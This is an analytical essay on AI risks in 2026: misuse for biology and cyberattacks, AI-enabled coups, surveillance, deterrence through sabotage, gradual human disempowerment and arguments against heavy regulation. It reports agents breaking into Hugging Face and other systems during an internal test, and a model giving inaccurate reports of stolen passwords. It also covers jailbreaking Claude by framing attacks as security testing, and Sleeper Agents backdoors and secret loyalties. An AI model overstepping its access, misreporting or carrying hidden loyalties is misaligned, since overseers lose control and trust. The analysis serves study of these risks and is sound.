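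The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people finished that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants were also beginners, and someone with a biology degree would be better at noticing a model's mistakes. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. By December 2026 the models were more than a year out of date.

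Computer attacks suit AI much better because they need no manual skill and an attacker usually finds out within seconds whether an attempt worked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete them. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), a paper from the institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same computing budget. In April the institute reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

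That is fast progress, but the simulated network had no staff defending it, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply most directly to small organisations with weak security. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can also get into a real company's systems, although its defenders contained the break-in.

The best-known case of deliberate misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the hackers had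 to check its results.

Outsiders could not verify much of this account because Anthropic published few technical details. The 80 to 90% figure measures only how much of the labour Claude did, and a state-backed group could probably have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude. The case is good evidence that AI lets skilled attackers take on more targets at once, but much weaker evidence that AI can turn an amateur into a skilled attacker, which is what matters most for attacks by small groups.

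### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to administer the country and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the National Assembly but were slow to carry out their orders. Lawmakers got into the chamber and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later said this was possible partly because the soldiers had obeyed half-heartedly.

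Armed robots that followed every order would not hesitate as human soldiers might. AI could also weaken other people's power to refuse. If tax officials went on strike, a president could have AI agents do their work, and a government that earned most of its revenue from automated companies would have less to fear from a general strike.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. First, a head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader personally and obey even illegal orders. Second, the head of an AI company could have its models trained to be secretly loyal to him, and if the army later used those models, he would have hidden influence over its weapons. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to millions of AI strategists, hackers and weapons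 designers while everyone else has much weaker systems.

Experiments make secret loyalty credible, even though it sounds the most like fiction of these outcomes. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with deliberate security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Inspectors can sometimes find hidden objectives, however. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four teams looked for one that the company had trained into a model. The three that could examine the model's parameters and training data found it, and the one that could only talk to the model did not. These models were far less capable than one that could plan a coup, and their hidden behaviours were much simpler than loyalty to a person.

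The main weakness of the coup argument, for now, is that software cannot control a street or guard a prison. Armies still consist mostly of people, and no government could run a country with the robots of 2026. The danger is more immediate where the work is already digital, as in planning, propaganda and surveillance. An elected leader also needs robots less, because the police and the army already obey him. AI could help such a leader most in gradually dismantling courts, opposition parties and a free press, which takes a lot of paperwork and many willing officials.

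Davidson and colleagues propose that companies train their models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to require military AI to obey the law rather than an individual, and to buy it from several suppliers. Using several suppliers is a particularly good suggestion because it doesn't rely on anyone finding a hidden flaw. A plotter who controlled one company would still face forces that used another company's systems.

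### Surveillance and lock-in

Surveillance has always taken a lot of people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 full-time staff and about 180,000 informers for a population of 16 million, but they could read or overhear only a fraction of what people wrote and said.

If each of those 16 million people spoke and wrote 20,000 words a day, they would produce about 430 billion tokens daily. A small language model costs roughly ten cents per million tokens, so using one to read everything would cost about $43,000 a day, or less than $16 million a year. Collecting the recordings would cost far more, and a small model would make many mistakes, but a government would no longer need many human listeners who might change sides.

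There is some evidence that AI surveillance already helps governments stay in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local authorities in China bought more facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases appeared to reduce later protests. The study covers an established government with a large police force, so it does not show that the technology could keep an otherwise weak regime in power.

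AI could cause lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse, by removing enough of the usual threats to a regime. Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, his allies turn on him, the public rebels or another country defeats him. To last indefinitely, a regime would need to withstand all of these. AI systems could keep applying a ruler's instructions after his death, and a ruler who relied on them would have fewer human allies to fear. Surveillance and automated force could stop a rebellion early.

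Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. The regime would have to dominate the world, or reach a settlement with other powers that none of them could break. It would also need AI systems that stayed loyal through every upgrade, so somebody would have to have solved the problem of controlling very capable AI. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could make such stability technically possible. Computers can keep many exact copies of a set of goals and correct errors in them, whereas human institutions gradually change from one generation to the next.

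Their argument shows that lock-in may be possible, but the regime would have to be extremely stable. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has only an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.07%. A much shorter dictatorship would still be a disaster for the people living under it, so governments can justify precautions against coups without settling whether any regime could last forever.

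### The incentive to strike first

A country that expects a rival to gain overwhelming military power has a reason to attack before that happens. This is true even if the rival has never threatened anyone, because nobody can be sure how it would behave once no other country could resist it.

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose country A would lose 100 points if country B gained a decisive lead in AI. An attack on B's data centres would cost A 15 points, including the damage from retaliation, and would have a 50% chance of preventing the lead. If p is the probability that B will otherwise gain that lead, attacking is worthwhile for A when:

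p × 0.5 × 100 > 15

This is true when p is above 30%. So A could decide to attack even if it thought B would probably fail. If A also expected B to move its computers underground next year, making an attack less likely to succeed, A would have a reason to attack sooner.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this pressure into a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each major power would make clear that it would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. A state would probably begin with spying and hidden interference in training, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally missile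 strikes on data centres. If each side knew the other would do this, neither would gain by making the attempt.

To make mistakes less likely, the proposal would also have governments agree on which projects count as threatening and improve their communication. They would build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, which can work even if the retaliation comes late. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so each side must know how close the other is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that judging this will be very hard. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they may miss a better algorithm. Senior officials in Washington said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it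 had trained for much less than leading American models cost.

Even good intelligence could lead to an unnecessary attack. Suppose B is close to a decisive lead in 50 of 1,000 possible situations. A's spies raise the alarm in 90% of those, but also in 10% of the other 950. That makes 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so after an alarm the chance that B is really close is only 32%. In the earlier example, A attacks when this chance is above 30%, so it would attack even though the alarm is probably false.

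The danger increases if both countries reason this way. If B expects A to attack on a false alarm, B may decide to strike first. AI Frontiers adds that spying could make matters worse, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress could also help the spy's country catch up.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal sets no clear limits that the countries could monitor, and questions whether the threats would be credible. A country that had tolerated each small step by its rival would find it hard to explain why the next one justified a missile strike. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that it would be hard to tell who was responsible for an attack. Training runs often fail because of ordinary faults, so a country might not know whether it had been sabotaged, and sabotage does little to deter a country that has not noticed it.

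In reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It adds that governments will be tempted to use sabotage whatever strategists recommend, and that the proposal makes this temptation less dangerous. Governments probably will be tempted, but this may not produce stable deterrence, because two rivals can both have reasons to attack without either being safer.

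*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence has the attraction of slowing both sides, whereas each side in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding up its own work. The paper nevertheless expects deterrence to delay advanced AI rather than stop it for good, and warns that the threat of sabotage could itself lead to war. It also notes that if companies protected their projects well against hackers, a rival could threaten them only with missiles.

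MAIM depends on AI projects remaining easy to damage, which puts it in conflict with a proposal from the research organisation RAND. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient, so that rivals would gain less by attacking it. In the example above, if protection reduced an attack's chance of success from 50% to 20%, A would need to be more than 75% sure of B's lead before attacking.

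Resilience looks like the safer basis for peace, because it makes attacks less attractive without requiring anyone to judge a rival's progress correctly. But it also protects a country that is trying to dominate the others. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, so that each side has less reason to fear the other's lead. This would be the best arrangement if the two countries could verify each other's restraint, but a new algorithm would be as hard to detect as it is under MAIM.

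### Whether to restrict access or spread it

Precautions against attacks by small groups can make a seizure of power easier. Keeping the most capable models inside a few companies stops most criminals from using them, but it gives those companies, and any government that controls them, the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Publishing the models would end that exclusive access, but it would also let criminals use them.

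The best argument for restriction is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A company can block people who use its hosted model to plan attacks, or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Anyone with modest skills can train away its safeguards. Defence may also be much slower than attack. A new virus could spread around the world in weeks, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to keep advanced AI chips and the parameters of dangerous models away from terrorists, much as they guard the materials for nuclear weapons.

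The best argument for openness is that nobody has earned sole control of this power. Restriction works only as long as the people in charge are trustworthy, and it removes many of the means of stopping them if they are not. With open models, opposition parties, journalists and small countries can use AI that no company or president can switch off. Independent researchers can also examine the parameters for hidden loyalties, but the successful teams in Anthropic's experiment had the training data too. A developer can publish the parameters and still keep that data secret.

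Supporters of openness also question how much harm restrictions prevent. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that an open model's risk should be measured by how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. The trial by Hong and colleagues made this kind of comparison, because its control group had internet access. Judging by its results, a ban on open models as capable as those of mid-2025 would have prevented little biological harm. The trial provides almost no evidence about models several times more capable, and a government that waited for proof of large harm would be too late to recall them.

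Openness does not fully protect against tyranny either, because whoever has the most chips can still run the most copies of an AI. The forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* raises the further problem that if many people have AI that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, a smaller group could cripple important systems at a critical moment in a coup. Wide access could therefore help plotters as well as the people trying to stop them.

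The decision to restrict access can differ from one ability to another. In computer security, defenders can use the same model as attackers to find a weakness and then repair it for everyone. Anthropic used this reasoning in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. This helps those who can install repairs quickly, but a hospital with old equipment may remain exposed for years. The case for restriction is stronger in biology, where no repair can reach every person overnight.

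Developers may also be able to publish a model without its most dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. These models did about as well on other subjects as models trained on the unfiltered data, and they resisted extensive further training meant to restore the knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a more capable model might work out what had been left out.

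Davidson and colleagues propose sharing powerful abilities among several institutions without giving them to the public. A legislature, the courts and independent auditors could have the same models as the president and the army, so no single office would have a monopoly. This is the most promising arrangement for abilities that are too dangerous to publish, provided the institutions are independent. In a country where the ruler already controls the courts and the legislature, giving all three the same model would change very little, and people there would have the strongest reason to want an open model.

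## The outcome in which people slowly lose influence and competence

People could also lose power without a coup or any AI system turning on its developers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to repeat them. If AI takes over these roles, people lose the leverage that came with them, even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

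### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions depend on them. For example, a government that wants a productive economy has to educate its people, even if its ministers don't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output and pay for labour about 60%, so most of the economy depends on people both as consumers and as workers.

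Both kinds of influence weaken as AI does more of the work. AI may also be better than people at pursuing whatever an institution already rewards, including harmful things such as making addictive products. Losses in one area can spread to others, because a company with few workers still has money for lobbying, and a government can use its power to change what people believe.

The argument about culture is less familiar. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which has always limited how far harmful ideas spread. If AI systems write, select and repeat most ideas, a belief could spread no matter how much it harmed its human followers.

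In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### One government, step by step

Suppose a country has a national income of $100 billion, of which $60 billion is wages, and the government taxes all income at 30%. Workers supply $18 billion of its $30 billion revenue. AI then triples national income while total wages stay the same. Revenue rises to $90 billion, but workers still supply $18 billion, now a fifth of the total. Workers as a group are no poorer, but the government could lose all the tax on wages and still have more than twice its old revenue.

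| Step | Why it looks reasonable | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts decisions on welfare benefits and officials approve them | Claimants wait days instead of months | Little at first |
| Officials lose the power to overrule it | Their changes make the decisions less accurate on average | An official who can refuse to apply a cruel rule |
| Companies replace staff with AI | Their rivals already have lower costs | Wages and the threat of a strike |
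| The government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income | It prevents poverty | The government's dependence on taxpayers |
| AI drafts the laws and explains them to ministers | The drafts contain fewer mistakes | Laws that voters can follow |
| The government cuts the payments to build data centres | Other countries are investing more | Much of their income, with little leverage to get it back |

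The second step can be hard to object to. Suppose the AI decides 98% of claims correctly, an official decides 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 68 of every 1,000 claims, and the AI will be right in 49 of those and the official in 19. A manager who wants claimants treated fairly therefore has a good reason to stop the official overruling the AI. But accuracy here means following the rules, and the official could also object to the rules themselves.

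Competition pushes people through most of these steps, so this outcome doesn't require a hostile AI system. A firm that keeps its human staff may go bankrupt, and a country that keeps slower human officials may fall behind its rivals. Regulation adds to the pressure, since employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but have few such obligations for AI. Expecting AI to replace workers can also speed up the replacement. For example, if students expect AI to replace translators, fewer will train for the job, and employers will then have even more reason to use AI.

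### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. The post's guess is that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they appear.

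Kulveit and colleagues answer that each system can follow its instructions while society as a whole moves away from what people want. The owner of a company can order its AI to keep human staff, but competition may make keeping them unaffordable. This answer works well for companies but less well for voters, who can impose the same rule on every company at once. The argument therefore depends on lobbying, persuasion or competition between countries preventing voters from doing so for years.

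Critics also expect people to live on investments instead of wages, perhaps with AI managing the money. That would help those who have investments, but it would also make them more dependent on the state, because they could not earn a living if they lost their savings and nobody wanted their labour. Wealth may not preserve influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners, who were rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but lost ground to industrialists.

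Formal authority can outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king no longer sets them or decides how to spend them. But the kings who lost that power noticed they were losing it, since Parliament fought a civil war against one and executed him, and another fled the country. People losing power to AI-run institutions might notice too, and they would have the advantage of acting while those institutions still needed them.

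*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) gives historical reasons to expect new work. The Industrial Revolution eliminated some occupations but created others, such as mechanics and machine operators, and institutions eventually adapted to printing, factories and nuclear weapons. Makrehchi expects AI to take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and human work to shift towards judgement and trust, but does not rule out a break with the past.

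Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to do the more complicated work. A system that could do nearly all mental work would also be able to do most of the new jobs. No earlier technology could do that, so the historical record cannot settle whether people would still find new work. Work that still needs people may become well paid for a time, but Genewein and colleagues point out that such bottlenecks also increase the pressure to automate that work.

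Redesigning institutions is the most promising response. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue progressively, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies and countries will try to avoid it. They also warn that solving the problem in one place can move it elsewhere, as when the government in the example replaces lost wages and citizens come to depend on it.

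The main evidence offered for the danger that people will lose influence once governments no longer need their work is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and has less need to please taxpayers. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that it matters a great deal which comes first. Pensioners also keep their influence, since governments court their votes although most no longer work. Neither example is fully reassuring, because Norway and every country with pensioners still depend on human labour.

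*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in these scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a serious weakness, because a financial crash, a strike or a major AI failure could interrupt the process and lead voters to reverse some of it. The argument works better as a warning about which dependencies to protect than as a forecast, because the forecast requires AI to replace nearly everyone and politics to fail for a long time.

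### What has happened to jobs

The most discussed sign that AI is replacing people concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford analysed American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen since late 2022 by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. There was no such fall among older workers in the same jobs. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%, but they found no widespread displacement.

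AI may not have caused all of the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. The decline also began when chatbots were new and not very capable. The gap remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firm and when they left out technology companies, which answers some of these objections. The decline is probably partly due to AI, but nobody has established how much.

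In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Their data ended in 2024, before agents could do long tasks.

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to figures available in August 2026. This increase is weak evidence of disempowerment, because a firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails counts the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers.

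### Persuasion and consent

People whose labour is no longer needed could still vote, so their influence would depend more on how they form their opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

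The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

The advantage came largely from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Claims seemed to persuade people whether or not they were true. Participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied.

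In the fourth experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations had also disappeared. A single conversation therefore does little lasting damage to anyone's independence. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

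The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion between friends. The software also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, though a real campaigner could do so. Researchers gave the AI the positions it argued for, so the experiments are better evidence that whoever runs the models could gain influence over the public than that people are losing influence to AI itself.

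### When people stop practising

Francesca Rossi told The Millennium Project in 2023 that badly governed AI might "infantilize" people, who could lose the ability to create good futures for themselves. There is now some evidence that people get worse at work they hand over to a machine, which is a narrower problem.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the rate was 22.4%. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying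 because the doctors were experienced and the AI had been in use for only a few months.

Students who use AI can fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 Turkish school students and gave some of them an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Those students did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the harm, so a chatbot's design partly determines how dependent students become.

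Losing a skill, such as long division, is harmless if nobody needs it again. It matters more when people need the skill to check an AI's work. A doctor who can no longer find a growth cannot tell when the software has missed one. The shortage of entry-level jobs could make this worse, because today's beginners are the people who would supervise AI in twenty years.

### Harm from AI that makes mistakes

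Pedro Domingos worries more about computers with too little intelligence than about those with too much. He told The Millennium Project that AI was already making many important decisions badly and that this danger got the least attention.

Domingos's remedy, more intelligent AI, does not correct a badly chosen goal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, describes an example. American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a program that predicted how much each patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Domingos is right that nobody had to intend the harm,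 but a more intelligent program would have predicted costs more accurately and been just as unfair.

Vint Cerf of Google was more concerned about information. He said people would need new ways to verify what AI systems produce, and that agents from different countries might misunderstand one another, with chaotic results. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about false claims supports his point about verification. So does *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, in which journalists found a significant problem in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news. Newer models probably do better, but people may check answers less as mistakes become rarer.

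An anonymous respondent from the Jing Dong AI Research Institute in China asked who should be responsible when AI causes losses. A Canadian tribunal faced an easy version of this question in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong advice about a refund. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

Compensation is harder to get when several companies supply parts of a system, or when a person loses something that is difficult to price. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, written to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that its maker was careless. It covers injury and damage to property, but not an unfair refusal of a loan or a benefit, for which claimants have to rely on other laws.

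The AI's mistakes also slow gradual disempowerment, because they give people a reason to keep appeals and human reviewers. The welfare office in the example stopped letting its officials overrule the AI only because the AI was usually right.

### Measurements that would give early warning

Average wages would be a poor warning sign. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. Total output would look excellent throughout. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would be a more useful sign. In the example, it fell from 60% to 20% while total wages stayed the same.

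Kulveit and colleagues also want statistics on AI's share of the economy, spending that no person supervises, and major company decisions that AI makes. Those decisions would be hard to count, because a manager who approves whatever the AI recommends still appears in the records as the decision-maker. They also suggest tracking how complicated laws become and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do.

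| What to measure | Early sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Wages as a share of tax revenue | A steady fall, even if pay is rising |
| Hiring of beginners in exposed jobs | The gap widens across many countries and industries |
| Work done without AI | Experienced staff do worse than they used to |
| Appeals against AI decisions | People stop winning, although outside checks still find errors |
| Opinions after months of using a chatbot | Regular users move towards the positions its supplier favours |

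Organisations could test their own oversight fairly cheaply. A welfare office might put 100 deliberately wrong decisions among a month's cases, without telling officials which ones, and correct them before anyone was affected. If officials caught 80 in the first year but only 30 when the test was repeated in the third, they would have lost much of their control over the decisions they signed.

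## The view that heavy regulation is the greater danger

Some people expect government restrictions on AI to do more harm than AI would do without them. Most of them accept some rules but object to particular measures, such as licences to build large models, bans on open-weight models and long pauses in development.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

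### Slow adoption, limited power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing a method, turning it into products, and adopting those products as separate steps that take time. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines, and the full benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station. Generative AI seemed to spread much faster, since 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

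Caution is one reason for the delay. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. In real hospitals the tool missed two thirds of cases. After failures like this, organisations try AI on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect dangerous systems to fail early. In their view, a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch them quickly would not be trusted to run a factory.

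Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI that manages a city's water may be able to work out how to empty a reservoir, but it can't do so if its controls allow only small changes in pressure. Many people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from a very capable system, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into limiting its power by restricting its access, installing automatic cut-offs and ensuring that people can reverse its actions.

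People who hold this view prefer resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, to "nonproliferation", which restricts who may have powerful AI. Such restrictions stop protecting anyone once a single capable model leaks. A model writing a persuasive email also lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters and secure browsers protect people whoever wrote the message and whatever tool they used.

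This is a good argument for stronger defences, but it depends on organisations still withholding power from their AI systems when competition rewards them for handing it over. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that careless companies tend to lose, as Cruise lost to Waymo in self-driving cars. But Cruise fell behind partly because regulators revoked its licence, so the example supports regulating how companies use AI, which they both favour.

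### How the argument fared in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but argued that the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. The two replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They pointed out that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. The danger from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

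Kapoor and Narayanan were fairly optimistic about defenders. For years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than people can, and free access to those tools improved security because defenders used them too. But the older tools only found flaws, whereas Claude Mythos Preview carried out a complete attack on a simulated company network. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They think restrictions can provide at most a few months' delay, which governments should use to protect these places.

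The July attack on Hugging Face is one piece of evidence for this view. Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had required limits on the American models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of their release. Those limits hampered Hugging Face's defense, while the OpenAI agents that carried out the attack had weaker safeguards than usual.

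The same attack is also the best evidence against their earlier claims that AI's risks come mainly from deployment and that a badly behaved system would fail in minor jobs before anyone gave it a major one. The agents did their damage during a test inside OpenAI, before any customer had adopted them, and Axios reports that they also got into other outside systems.

Adoption has been uneven. The computer scientist Cal Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers last winter, and most had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents. He found the speed of the change stunning, though he has since questioned whether the story is that simple. The Mint column *Data-centre slowdown* observes that most businesses are still adopting AI slowly. Programming is unusually easy to hand over to AI because developers can test the result. It may therefore be a poor guide to adoption in medicine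 or law, but it is also the work that matters most for AI self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did counts somewhat against this prediction, but does not refute it, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a tiny sacrifice.

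In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said in July that their framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The "unless and until" qualification is sensible, but it leaves the main dispute open because many supporters of strict rules fear exactly that discontinuity. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up makes the qualification more important.

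### Who benefits from a licence

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires the regulation it faces and shapes it for its own benefit. Regulation can favour large companies by imposing a fixed cost. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

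The suspicion grew in September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the proposal may be sincere but points out that extra time would also be strategically useful to the leading companies.

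A safety rule is not wrong just because its supporters have a commercial motive, and governments can largely protect start-ups by applying costly rules only to the largest developers. A start-up then pays nothing until it can afford to comply. This works while dangerous models are expensive to train. As they become cheaper, governments must either leave some of them unregulated or extend the rules to small companies.

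Ben Goertzel expects AGI to turn out worse under government control, especially if the military is in charge. A military project would probably be secret and would train its systems to defeat an enemy, which would make outside checks harder. Goertzel has a commercial interest in decentralised AI, but his concern is reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their 2025 analysis, so their argument for calm does not cover the systems that worry him most.

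### How far enforcement would have to go

Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent, though computing power comes closest. As computing gets cheaper, inspectors would have more and more developers to watch.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands on governments to grow. A licence for large models achieves little if people can download a similar model, so officials would next restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strict controls to say in advance where they would stop. The request is fair because a surveillance system set up for AI could easily outlast the danger.

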